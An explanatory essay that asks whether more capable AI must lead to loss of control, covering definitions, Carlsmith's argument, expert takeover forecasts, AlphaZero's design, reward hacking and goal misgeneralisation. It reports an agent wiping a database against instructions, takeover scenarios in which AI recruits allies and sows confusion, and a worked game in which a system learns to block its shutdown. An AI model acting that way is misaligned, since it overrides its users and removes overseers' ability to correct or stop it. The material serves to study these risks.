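# Does greater capability in AI systems inevitably mean loss of control?

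## What the claim says and what it would take for it to be true

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop one or more AI systems. Some researchers hold that this is inevitable if AI systems keep growing more capable. Others reply that highly capable systems, such as chess programs, have existed for decades and show no drive to escape human control. ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) recounts that the British mathematician Alan Turing expected as early as 1951 that machines would one day take charge of people. Within ten years Norbert Wiener, also a mathematician, was warning that people would be unable to stop intelligent machines from pursuing their own objectives.

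### Capability, control and alignment

Capability is what a system can do, and developers measure it on specified tasks. For example, a phone app may be able to translate a photographed French menu into good English. Its score on a translation test doesn't show what else the app tends to do, such as sending the menu photo to an advertiser.

Control is people's ability to reliably direct, correct and stop a system. A driver has control of a car as long as the steering, brakes and ignition work every time, not just nine times in ten.

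Alignment is how well a system's goals or tendencies match the ones its developers intended. Suppose the owners of a video site want to recommend films that viewers will be glad they watched, but their program learns to recommend whatever keeps viewers on the site longest. The program is misaligned, though the owners can still switch it off.

A system can be misaligned and still be under control. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, write that alignment with the developer is sufficient for control but not necessary, because safety measures might hold a misaligned system in check. There are two reasons to question whether alignment is sufficient. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a study from the AI testing group Apollo Research, point out that a system with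 the right goals may still malfunction. And a system that serves its developer faithfully may leave everybody else with no say over it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, argue that control always belongs to a particular person or group at a particular level, so one group may have control in a situation where another has lost it.

A narrow system is built for a single bounded task. The chess program Stockfish, for example, only chooses chess moves. An open-ended agent pursues varied tasks over many steps by acting in the world, usually through a computer. Asked to arrange a family holiday, it might compare flights, write to hotels, pay a deposit and start again when the airline cancels. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a very capable agent of this kind, which he calls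 "powerful AI". It would be smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, have every interface that a person working remotely has, and be able to carry out tasks lasting days or weeks on its own. Forecasts of lost control are mostly about agents like that, although much of the reassurance comes from narrow programs like Stockfish.

### What counts as losing control

Two widely used definitions of loss of control differ by one clause. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers the risk that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, a consensus document by a large panel of experts, adds the condition that there is "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues apply both definitions to a real event, in which a coding agent wiped an entire production database although its user had explicitly told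 it to change nothing. The user had arguably lost control under the European definition, but not under the report's, because people could easily regain control.

The choice of wording greatly affects any judgment about inevitability. The claim has already come true under the looser wording, though it is not very interesting, while under the stricter wording it is a prediction of something that has never happened.

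Stix and colleagues respond by replacing the yes-or-no question with degrees. They order events by severity (how many people an event harms, and how badly) and by persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm):

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily. The wiped database belongs here.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage. Containing it is difficult but possible, perhaps at great cost.
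- **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent. Human extinction is the standard example.

The group separates a deviation from something worse with a threshold borrowed from the US Department of Homeland Security, about $1.4 billion in inflation-adjusted losses. The categories are more useful than the measurements behind them. In the 130 works it reviewed, the group found only 12 loss-of-control scenarios concrete enough to estimate the monetary losses, and four of those end in extinction. It also used the same estimate for severity and persistence, so the two axes of its chart don't measure separate things.

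The way control fails is separate from how severe the failure is. *Active* loss of control happens when a system acts against correction or oversight. Paul Christiano, who heads the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, described an example in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. In his scenario, a system recruits human allies and plays people with conflicting goals against each other, until an ordinary person cannot tell an AI out of control from a government abusing AI (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

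*Passive* loss of control happens when people hand over decisions because competitors do, or because the system is usually right, and the decisions become too complex to follow or take back. The system does not resist. A retailer that lets software set every price, and ten years later employs nobody who could do the job by hand, has partly lost control in this way. Chin and colleagues insist that people can lose control, as the retailer did, without an AI system gaining it, and with systems far below superhuman ability.

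### Inevitable, default or possible

The sentence "more capable AI means loss of control" can express any of three claims.

1. Loss of control is *inevitable*: however people build and manage AI, control fails once systems are capable enough.
2. Loss of control is the *default*: control fails if developers carry on with present methods, though other methods or a halt could prevent it.
3. Loss of control is *possible*: at least one realistic course of events ends in it.

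The claim that greater capability inevitably leads to loss of control is stronger than the claim that it does so by default. A bath with the tap running overflows by default, but not inevitably, because someone may turn the tap off. A single realistic path on which capability rises and people keep control would refute inevitability, but it would not refute the default claim if no developer is on that path. Evidence that a disaster could happen supports only the claim that loss of control is possible.

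The claim that loss of control is inevitable is easiest to defend if it sets no date. If there is some chance of a serious failure every year, the probability of at least one failure grows over time. At 1% a year, it reaches 63% after a century and keeps rising towards certainty. Stix and colleagues make a similar argument without figures. They expect economic and strategic pressure to put capable systems into critical work with wide permissions, until society reaches a "state of vulnerability" in which a misaligned system or a plain malfunction could set off a loss of control. Because nobody can rule out malfunctions in advance, they think it highly unlikely that society would never face such a threat.

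Facing a threat does not amount to losing control, and the same group recommends ways to hold the vulnerable state "in a condition of perennial suspension". The arithmetic also assumes that the yearly risk never shrinks. If the risk starts at 1% a year and halves every decade, the total over all future time is about 18%. A claim of inevitability with no date attached must therefore also assume that people will never get better at safety quickly enough. That assumption is partly about institutions, so facts about machines alone cannot establish it.

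### Carlsmith's chain of six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gives the most explicit argument for how capability could lead to loss of control. It concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power in today's world, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans using models of the world, and those models represent with reasonable accuracy what gaining power over people would achieve. Carlsmith asks whether such systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070, and gives each premise a probability, assuming all the earlier premises hold. The labels below are from *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026), a critique of the argument.

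| Premise | Content | Probability, given the rows above | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment Difficulty | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
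| Power-Seeking | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do, say, more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently without power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That outcome destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Since each figure already takes the earlier ones for granted, one may multiply them even though the premises are connected:

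0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Carlsmith rounded this to 5%, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The original figures in the right-hand column give a 13.5% chance of a trillion dollars of damage (roughly six Hurricane Katrinas), which would be at least a bounded loss of control, and a 5.4% chance of permanent disempowerment. The last row adds a value judgement, which someone interested only in control can leave out.

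The probability of the whole chain is the product of the probabilities of its six links, so it equals 1 only if every link is certain. If five links were certain and Alignment Difficulty stayed at 40%, the result would be 40%. If all six were at 95%, it would be about 74%. To reach 90%, the links would have to average slightly more than 98% each. Anyone who relies on this chain to call the outcome inevitable has to believe that no technical discovery, refusal to deploy or response to early accidents could break any link.

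Carlsmith warns that multiplying the premises' probabilities can also make the risk look too small. People hesitate to call any single premise nearly certain, so each added premise tends to lower the total. The conclusion might also come true while a premise is false, for instance if a system without all three properties sought power anyway, and he would add a percentage point or two for such cases. On the other hand, he notes that he discusses the subject mostly with people who already worry about it, which could push his estimate up. He calls his numbers unstable, and there is little reason to rely on them more than he does. The argument's structure is more durable than its numbers, because anyone who disagrees has to say which premise they dispute.

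Thorstad lists several ways to challenge Carlsmith's argument, such as doubting that anybody will be able to build such systems by 2070, asking which kind of disempowerment to expect, or denying that a future without humanity would be a catastrophe. He himself challenges the middle steps, Alignment Difficulty and Power-Seeking. The leading arguments for those steps rely on instrumental convergence, the thesis that some means, such as survival and resources, serve almost any goal. If he is right, active loss of control becomes much less likely. Passive loss of control does not depend on those steps, and Carlsmith's argument does not cover it.

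### Who holds which claim

Fewer people defend strict inevitability than the public debate suggests. Among recent writings, *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, an opinion article published in Scientific American before the release of GPT-5, comes closest. Its author speaks of a one-in-a-trillion chance of success. But Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher interviewed for the article, allowed that research might raise the chance of aligned and controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%.

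The default claim has much stronger support. *The Problem* sets out the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the technical side of the subject for two decades. MIRI expects human extinction if researchers use anything like present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities. Its research leadership puts the probability at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon. MIRI also expects that people could in principle build AI without the defects it describes, but it sees no realistic hope of this in the near term. It calls on governments to halt development, which would be pointless if the outcome could not be changed.

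Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gives lower odds and is less certain of them. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (October 2026), he put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. He says the figure is not precise and reflects how many basic debates remain open, and he thinks human actions over the next two to ten years will determine the result. According to *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, a podcast interview summary, he believes AI companies' safety plans could work but finds it alarming that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

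Christiano's lectures in November 2026 drew the most attention. He began by announcing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", according to the transcript in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026). By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing goals are in charge on Earth, and that a person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as one trying to stop the US military. He put the risk for the coming year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). For three years he put it at nearly 50% if the laboratories fail to take proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*).

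In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), Christiano also gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. If that forecast and the 10% cover roughly the same twelve months, then even Christiano, who is among the most alarmed people in the field, considers the capability about three times as likely as the takeover. Some of that gap may exist only because a takeover would come later. He also thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. That estimate is grim, but it leaves room for several approaches together, or for a new one.

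Amodei disagrees that misalignment is inevitable "or even probable, from first principles", but he regards it as a real risk. He thinks trained systems behave too unpredictably for anyone to claim that nothing can go wrong. By September 2026, ABC7 reports, he was warning that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies devoted more time to safeguards.

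Another objection is that capability alone does not determine whether people lose control of AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect rapid progress, but argue that its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They call the belief that superintelligence will overcome every human and organisational obstacle "technological determinism", and they attribute it to both AI executives and the industry's fiercest critics. They see alignment as one of many defences. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Kapoor and Narayanan had already objected to treating AI as something like a separate species. After AI agents broke into outside computer systems during tests in 2026, the two took a position between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities in *The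 AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026).

Nearly all these people accept that loss of control is possible, and experiments offer modest support for that view. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of systems released up to mid-2025 and judged active loss of control "weakly plausible". That rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the outcome. The dispute is over the default claim, which depends on four questions of fact. Does skill at a task bring goals about the world outside the task? Would a system with such goals seek power over people to achieve those goals? Even if neither happens, can human control fail because people give it away? And what have the most capable systems done so far when developers let them act?

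## How game-playing systems work and why their skill stays inside the game

Game-playing programs are a good first test of whether a system that becomes skilled at a task also develops goals about the world outside it. They play far better than any human, and their designers have published their inputs, outputs and training rewards. The best-documented examples come from the AI company DeepMind, now Google DeepMind. Its AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go in 2017, and its successor AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by almost the same method.

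### How AlphaGo Zero chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. AlphaGo Zero processes the board with a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, or parameters. The network's only input is 17 grids of ones and zeros, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Eight grids show the stones of the player to move, in the current position and the seven before it. Eight more show the opponent's stones in the same positions, and one shows which colour is to move.

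The network outputs a list of 362 probabilities, **p**, one for each of the 361 points on the grid and one for passing. A high probability marks a move worth considering. The network also outputs a number, *v*, between −1 and 1, which estimates the result for the player to move. A value near 1 means a likely win.

The program plays much better by looking ahead than by playing the move with the highest probability. It contains the rules of Go, so it can work out the board that any sequence of moves would produce. From the current position, it follows one line of moves until it reaches a position it has not examined. It runs the network on that position and uses the resulting *v* to update its estimate for every move along the line. In training, AlphaGo Zero repeated this 1,600 times before each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. Researchers call the procedure Monte Carlo tree search.

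A formula decides which line to follow. In each position *s*, the program takes the move *a* with the largest Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where

U(s, a) = c_puct × P(s, a) × √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

- Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through this move, from the point of view of the player choosing it.
- U(s, a) is a bonus for moves that the search has neglected.
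- P(s, a) is the probability that the network gave the move before any search.
- N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, and Σ_b N(s, b) is the total for all legal moves *b* in that position.
- c_puct is a constant that sets how much exploring the program does.

Suppose a position has three legal moves, the search has made 100 visits, and c_puct is 1. AlphaZero gives an untried move a Q of 0, according to the *Alphazero Primer*, a guide from the developers of the open-source chess program Leela Chess Zero.

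| Move | P | N | Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 80 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| B | 0.36 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The search tries C next because it has not checked C yet, even though the network rated it poorly. If the new position turns out to be worth −0.20, C's average becomes −0.20 and its bonus halves to 0.20. Its total drops to about zero, so the search goes back to A.

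When the search ends, the program converts the visit counts into a second set of probabilities, π:

π(a) = N(s, a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b N(s, b)^(1/τ)

Here τ, the "temperature", controls how much the program varies its play. At τ = 1, the program plays a move with 80 of the 100 visits 80% of the time. As τ approaches 0, its chance of playing the most-visited move approaches 100%.

Much of these systems' strength comes from search, or looking ahead at possible moves. Go and chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. AlphaGo Zero's network alone was rated 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015. With search, it was rated 5,185.

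### How self-play supplies the training data

AlphaGo Zero learned by reinforcement learning, a training method that makes actions more likely when they are followed by a higher score. It began with random parameters and used no human games. The program played against itself, and the rules of Go determined the winner at the end of each game. For every position, it stored the board, the move probabilities from its search, and the game's final result, recorded as +1 if the player to move won and −1 if that player lost.

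Training then adjusted the network to reduce an error score, or loss:

l = (z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term is larger when the forecast is worse. If the network predicted 0.6 and the player lost, the term is (−1 − 0.6)² = 2.56, but if the player won, it is 0.16. The second term gets smaller as the network's probabilities, p(a), come closer to the search's probabilities, π(a), so the network learns to estimate without searching what the search took 1,600 tries to find. In the third term, θ stands for the network's parameters, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and *c* is a small constant (0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero). This term keeps parameters small unless larger ones improve the predictions.

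A better network improves the search, which then gives the network better moves to copy. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes the program as becoming its own teacher. In the first three-day run, the program played 4.9 million games against itself.

AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), needed only modest changes to this method. It added draws, scored as 0, and did not use the symmetry of the Go board, which chess lacks. It also updated one network continually, whereas AlphaGo Zero had replaced its best player only when a new version won more than 55% of test games.

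*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, presents AlphaZero as the first program to be both general and strong. Its training method is general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. The chess network could not take a Go board as input because its input consists of 8 × 8 grids.

### Stockfish and the record of play

Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program, instead looks ahead by assuming that each side will choose its best move, and it skips any line that a sensible opponent would never allow. This method, alpha-beta search, lets it examine vast numbers of positions quickly. The version that AlphaZero faced in 2017 judged each position by adding up weighted features that people had designed, such as the material on the board and the safety of the king.

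That contrast has since faded. Stockfish's developers removed its handcrafted evaluation in version 16.1, and the program now relies on a neural network, though it still uses alpha-beta search. For version 19, released in 2026, they trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a Leela network, whose approach descends from AlphaZero's. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), which also covers programs that play without search, gives the computer ratings for 19 April 2026 as 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela.

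An early version of AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, by 4 games to 1 in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero overtook that version after 36 hours of training and beat it 100–0 after 72 hours. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

In chess, AlphaZero outperformed Stockfish after four hours of training. Silver, Hubert and colleagues report in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* that AlphaZero won 155 games of a 1,000-game match, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish. It also won 91.2% of its shogi games against the champion program Elmo and 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero.

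Even inside the game, this skill has gaps. The essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* shows a position in which White has extra pieces but no way to break through. A human can see at once that the game is a draw, yet Stockfish rates White as winning until it searches far enough ahead to reach the rule that ends a game after 50 moves without progress. The essay presents this as a cause for concern, because a system may have blind spots that a beginner would notice and still beat everybody.

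### Why more training or search does not produce resistance to shutdown

Suppose an engineer plans to switch off AlphaZero's computer at move 30 of a chess game. The program could resist only if the planned shutdown affected which moves it chose, and its design makes that impossible.

The network's input covers the pieces, whose turn it is, repeated positions, castling rights and two move counters. It contains nothing about the engineer, the power supply or the time of day. The same position therefore produces the same input whether the game is about to be shut down or will run to the end. The network computes its output from the input alone, so it must give the same probabilities and the same forecast in both cases.

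The program also can't act on the shutdown through its output. Each move only takes a piece from one square to another, so no move can block a switch or copy the program to another machine. Training never gave the program a better score for staying on, because the training loss depends on the result of the game, and a game that stops halfway has no result.

Neither more search nor more training would change this. The search builds its tree out of legal moves, so looking ten times further ahead only reaches positions deeper in the game and reveals nothing about the room where the computer stands. More training continues to reduce the same loss on the same kind of data, and its natural limit is perfect chess. Silver and colleagues mention a common belief that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. If so, a perfect program would draw against its equal and exploit everyone else's mistakes,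 but it would still have no way to detect that someone was about to unplug it.

Even in a larger network, parameters that represented something outside the game, such as the engineer, would not improve any prediction about the board, and the third term of the loss would push them towards zero.

These programs sometimes end their own activity. AlphaGo Zero resigns when its estimated chance of winning drops below a threshold, which its designers set so that it would give up fewer than 5% of the games it could have won. Stockfish 19 prints an error message and exits if it receives an invalid position. Programmers wrote both behaviours in, so they are not evidence that the programs are cooperative, but they do show that what a program's training optimises has little to do with whether the program keeps running.

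It is possible to design a game in which the same algorithm would learn to resist. Imagine chess with an extra rule: there is a 10% chance that an interruption will end the game, and a player may spend a turn blocking it. Suppose a position is worth 0.50 if play continues, and 0.40 after a turn spent on blocking. If an interruption counts as a loss, playing on is worth

0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.35

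and the search will prefer to block, at 0.40. If an interruption counts as a draw, playing on is worth 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.45, and the search will leave the switch alone. The algorithm is identical in the two versions. What changed from ordinary chess was that the program could represent an interruption and affect it, and what decided whether it resisted was how the designers scored one.

### Listing every move in advance

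Another reason to be calm about a chess program is that chess has a short list of possible moves. A person can read the whole list before switching the program on, without knowing how the program works.

One can count the moves by starting square and finishing square. On an empty board, straight-line moves by rooks and queens connect 896 ordered pairs of squares, and diagonal moves connect another 560. Knights add 336. Every move by a king or pawn, including castling, uses a pair that is already on the list, except that a pawn reaching the far side must also turn into another piece. There are 22 ways for a white pawn to get there and 22 for a black one, with four pieces to choose from each time:

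896 + 560 + 336 + (44 × 4) = 1,968

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) gives the same number of possible moves for its chess network, built at Google DeepMind. AlphaZero has 4,672 outputs because its designers used the same 73 move types for each of the 64 squares. Many of these moves would take a piece off the board, and the program sets the probability of any illegal move to zero.

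Someone who spent five seconds checking each of the 1,968 moves would finish in under three hours and would find that the worst of them could lose a game. Any move the program plays will be one that this person has already checked, whatever the position and however strange the program's reasons. The inspector therefore does not need to predict which move the program will choose, which would be hopeless because chess has around 10^47 possible positions, according to *Learning to Play*.

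The inspection works partly because there are few outputs, but also because chess moves have so little effect on anything else, alone or together. They combine into an astronomical number of sequences, but every sequence is just a game of chess. Each of the hundred or so keys on a computer keyboard is also harmless by itself, but a system that can press them repeatedly can write any email or program, and checking the keys one at a time reveals nothing about the results. If someone wired a chess program to a crane so that each move swung a real load, the same 1,968 outputs would need a very different inspection.

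Ruoss and colleagues rely on this sort of boundary when they discuss the risks of their research. They expect large AI models to have significant consequences for society, but say concerns about those consequences do not apply to closed domains such as chess.

### Does a chess program want to win?

People in this debate agree that Stockfish is safe but disagree about why. MIRI's essay *The Problem* uses chess programs to illustrate the single-minded pursuit of a goal. An online reply, *Chess bots do not have goals*, objects that a chess program is not trying to win.

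As the reply points out, such a program doesn't protest when its opponent makes an illegal move, set traps for weaker players or seek out more games in order to win more often. It also receives no reward for winning after training. AlphaZero's input includes earlier positions, however, so the reply's claim that such a program doesn't know successive boards come from the same game is wrong in its case.

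Many different goals would lead a program to choose the same legal chess moves. One might be to win by any means available in the real world, while another might concern only the board. Training on chess cannot favour the first over the second, because both always lead to the same moves. The author concludes that "trying to win" is a good description of the program on the board but a poor one everywhere else.

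A MIRI staff member who worked on *The Problem* answered that chess programs do pursue a goal. They are safe because they have "a very small action space", meaning a small set of possible outputs, and people can generate all of those in advance and check them. With a truly general system nobody can do this. The staff member had never heard anyone at MIRI suggest that enough optimisation would make a chess program dangerous. *The Problem* brought up chess to answer people who say that AI will never beat humans at intellectual tasks, or will never pursue an aim over a long period. (Whether long tasks require goals is a separate dispute.)

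Part of the dispute is over what "goal" means. A system is *goal-directed* if it chooses actions, and changes them when obstacles appear, to bring about a particular outcome. The chess program Stockfish meets this definition within a game, because it looks for another way to win when an opponent defends against an attack, but it does nothing if somebody knocks the board over. Both sides accept these facts, and the reply even allows a weaker sense of "goal" in which the program has one.

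The reason chess programs are safe matters when developers build less confined systems. If chess programs are safe because they lack goals about the world, a more widely capable system could be safe for the same reason, provided its training did not create such goals. People worried about that system should study its training. If chess programs are safe only because they can affect little outside the game, every new tool or permission removes some of the protection, and people should study what the system can affect.

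Chess alone can't show whether a program accepts interruption because it lacks a motive to resist or because it lacks the means. A program with no interest in winning and one that wanted to win at any cost would both have to respond with a legal move. The imaginary game with the interruption separates these explanations. If the designers merely added a "block the switch" output to a finished AlphaZero, the program would have no learned reason to use it. It would learn to use it only if they also trained it in games where blocking improved the score. A system therefore needs the means to resist, but its training determines whether and how it uses them.

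During the exchange, the reply's author moved towards a similar position, deciding that the narrowness of the training mattered more than the number of outputs. The author thought that even a language model, which can produce any text, could learn to play good chess without coming to want to win.

The two sides came closest on theorem provers, programs that search for mathematical proofs. The reply's author offered them as an example of a useful system that could be safe. The MIRI staff member guessed that the vast majority are safe, even under heavy optimisation, but said much depends on how people build them. Unlike chess moves, possible proofs can't all be listed in advance, but a separate program can check each proof the prover produces. If the prover can only submit proofs to that checker, it can affect little else, despite its enormous number of outputs.

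## What the record of narrow systems proves and what it leaves open

Some other highly capable systems have a record as uneventful as that of game programs. AlphaFold, another DeepMind program, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, often in minutes, where laboratory work could take months or years. Video generators turn a sentence into a film clip that few people could make by hand. Neither kind of system is known to have tried to gather money, copy itself or keep an engineer from switching it off. If capability led to a drive for power, some sign of it should have appeared by now.

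People made this argument the week AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Scientific American's *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse* called the victory a relatively narrow achievement, although it predicted that machines would replace people at any well-defined task. Video generators strengthen the argument. A chess program might stay under control only because it has so few possible moves, but a video generator can produce more clips than anyone could list.

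In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) extends the argument to more general systems. A system can tend to bring about a result without taking every opportunity to do so. A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C without trying to gain control of its power supply. Grace imagines software that plans strategy for the retailer Walmart and forecasts its markets, but does nothing outlandish to raise profits because it learned to behave like someone running a shop. She also thinks buyers may prefer such systems, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules. She presents this as a gap in the case for alarm that someone may be able to fill.

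### A Bayesian test

Bayes' rule shows how much a calm record should change someone's mind. It multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how strongly that hypothesis predicted the evidence, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. Take three hypotheses:

- *Capability alone*: any system that becomes capable enough seeks power.
- *Capability plus goals*: a capable system seeks power only if it is also general and has goals about the world outside its task.
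- *Never*: capability does not lead to power-seeking under any conditions.

Suppose someone starts by giving each a probability of one in three. If *capability alone* is true, a superhuman narrow system might still look calm, perhaps because observers missed the signs, so let the chance of that be 20%. The other two hypotheses both predict that a narrow system will be calm, so let the chance be 100% for each. After one calm system, the probability of *capability alone* is

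(1/3 × 0.2) / (1/3 × 0.2 + 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1) ≈ 9%

| Calm narrow systems | Capability alone | Capability plus goals | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 9.1% | 45.5% | 45.5% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 49.8% | 49.8% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 49.99% | 49.99% |

Five systems that don't seek power all but refute *capability alone*. They should also reassure people a little, because they lower the probability that capability ever leads to power-seeking from 67% to 50%. But they don't help us choose between *never* and *capability plus goals*. Someone who began by thinking *never* was eight times as likely as *capability plus goals* will still think so after seeing a thousand chess programs that don't seek power.

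The table treats the five systems as independent evidence, but they are not fully independent, because Leela's approach descends from AlphaZero's. The 20% should arguably be nearly 100%, since a program that can only make chess moves would appear well behaved whatever its goals. With that figure, the record of behaviour proves almost nothing. AlphaZero's design is better evidence against *capability alone*, because it made the system superhuman without any way to detect a shutdown or any reward for avoiding one.

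Only a general agent with goals about the world could help us distinguish the other two hypotheses, so testing one would be more useful than building any number of further chess programs. Suppose that if *capability plus goals* is true, such an agent has a 60% chance of seeking power in a fair test, and that if *never* is true, there is a 2% chance that testers would wrongly conclude it did. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, seeing one agent that seemed to seek power would raise the probability of *capability plus goals* to 97%, while seeing one that did not would lower it to 29%.

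### Why counting systems misleads

Most highly capable AI systems show no drive to go rogue, but this depends heavily on which systems people have built. Suppose 990 of 1,000 capable systems are narrow and 10 are general agents. If all 10 agents sought power and no narrow system did, 99% of the systems would still not seek power.

Suppose instead that none of the 1,000 systems seeks power. A standard way to express the remaining uncertainty is to find the highest rate of power-seeking that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no cases. For the 990 narrow systems, that rate is about 0.3%. For the 10 agents it is 26%, since 0.74 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.05. Pooling the two groups would apply the narrow systems' low limit to the agents, even though 10 agents are too few to support it.

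Mind Matters' *Why AI Chess Champs Are Not Taking Over the World* quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos: "Games are a very, very unusual thing." The article, from an advocacy site that promotes human exceptionalism, concludes that skill at closed games will not carry over to the messy real world. But if games are that unusual, there is equally little reason to expect systems outside games to stay under control just because game programs have.

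*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, an online essay about the language models of 2023, goes further. It argues that people worry about systems that can model the world and plot as humans do, so a system that cannot plot provides no evidence about one that can. A commenter called this overstated because careful experiments on existing systems could still produce useful data. The essay's author conceded that the title might not have been the most accurate.

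The essay's argument could also make people's fear impossible to disprove, if they decide that every system that behaves safely was never the dangerous kind. They can avoid this by specifying which properties are dangerous before they look at a system's behaviour, as *capability plus goals* does.

### A boat that never finished the race

Narrow systems have shown no drive for power, but they have often done things their designers did not want. One cause is *reward hacking*, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

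In 2016 researchers at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players are supposed to finish the course quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that an agent that scored high would also race well.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how an agent playing a boat-racing game found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it scored 20% more on average than human players.

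The agent did exactly what its training rewarded. DeepMind (2020) explains that the points for targets changed the best strategy from racing to circling. Designers can add helpful rewards along the way without this side effect if they base them on position. In the simplest version, each place on the course has a value Φ, and moving from place *s* to place *s′* earns

Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

A boat that advances from 30 to 50 gains 20 points and loses them if it drifts back, so it gains nothing by going in circles.

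The agent steered a boat inside a game, so people could easily stop the circling by closing the game. OpenAI did not test whether the agent would resist, and nothing in its account suggests that the agent could detect an attempt to stop it. People could also correct the agent by changing the score or retraining it. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented the problem.

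### Agents that learned the wrong goal

A system trained with the right reward can still learn the wrong goal if that goal happened to coincide with the intended one during training. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*. Langosco, Koch and colleagues first demonstrated it experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

One experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and dodges obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned points only by touching the coin, which was worth 10. In training, the coin was always at the far right, against a wall. The researchers then tested the agent with the coin in random places. It still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same score on every training level, and going right seems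 to have been easier to learn.

The agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that could not see it would have, so it did not ignore the coin completely.

The keys-and-chests experiment comes closer to the worry about power. An agent moved through a maze, picking up keys and using each one to open a chest, and was rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. In testing the ratio was reversed, and the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless and fetching them wasted time.

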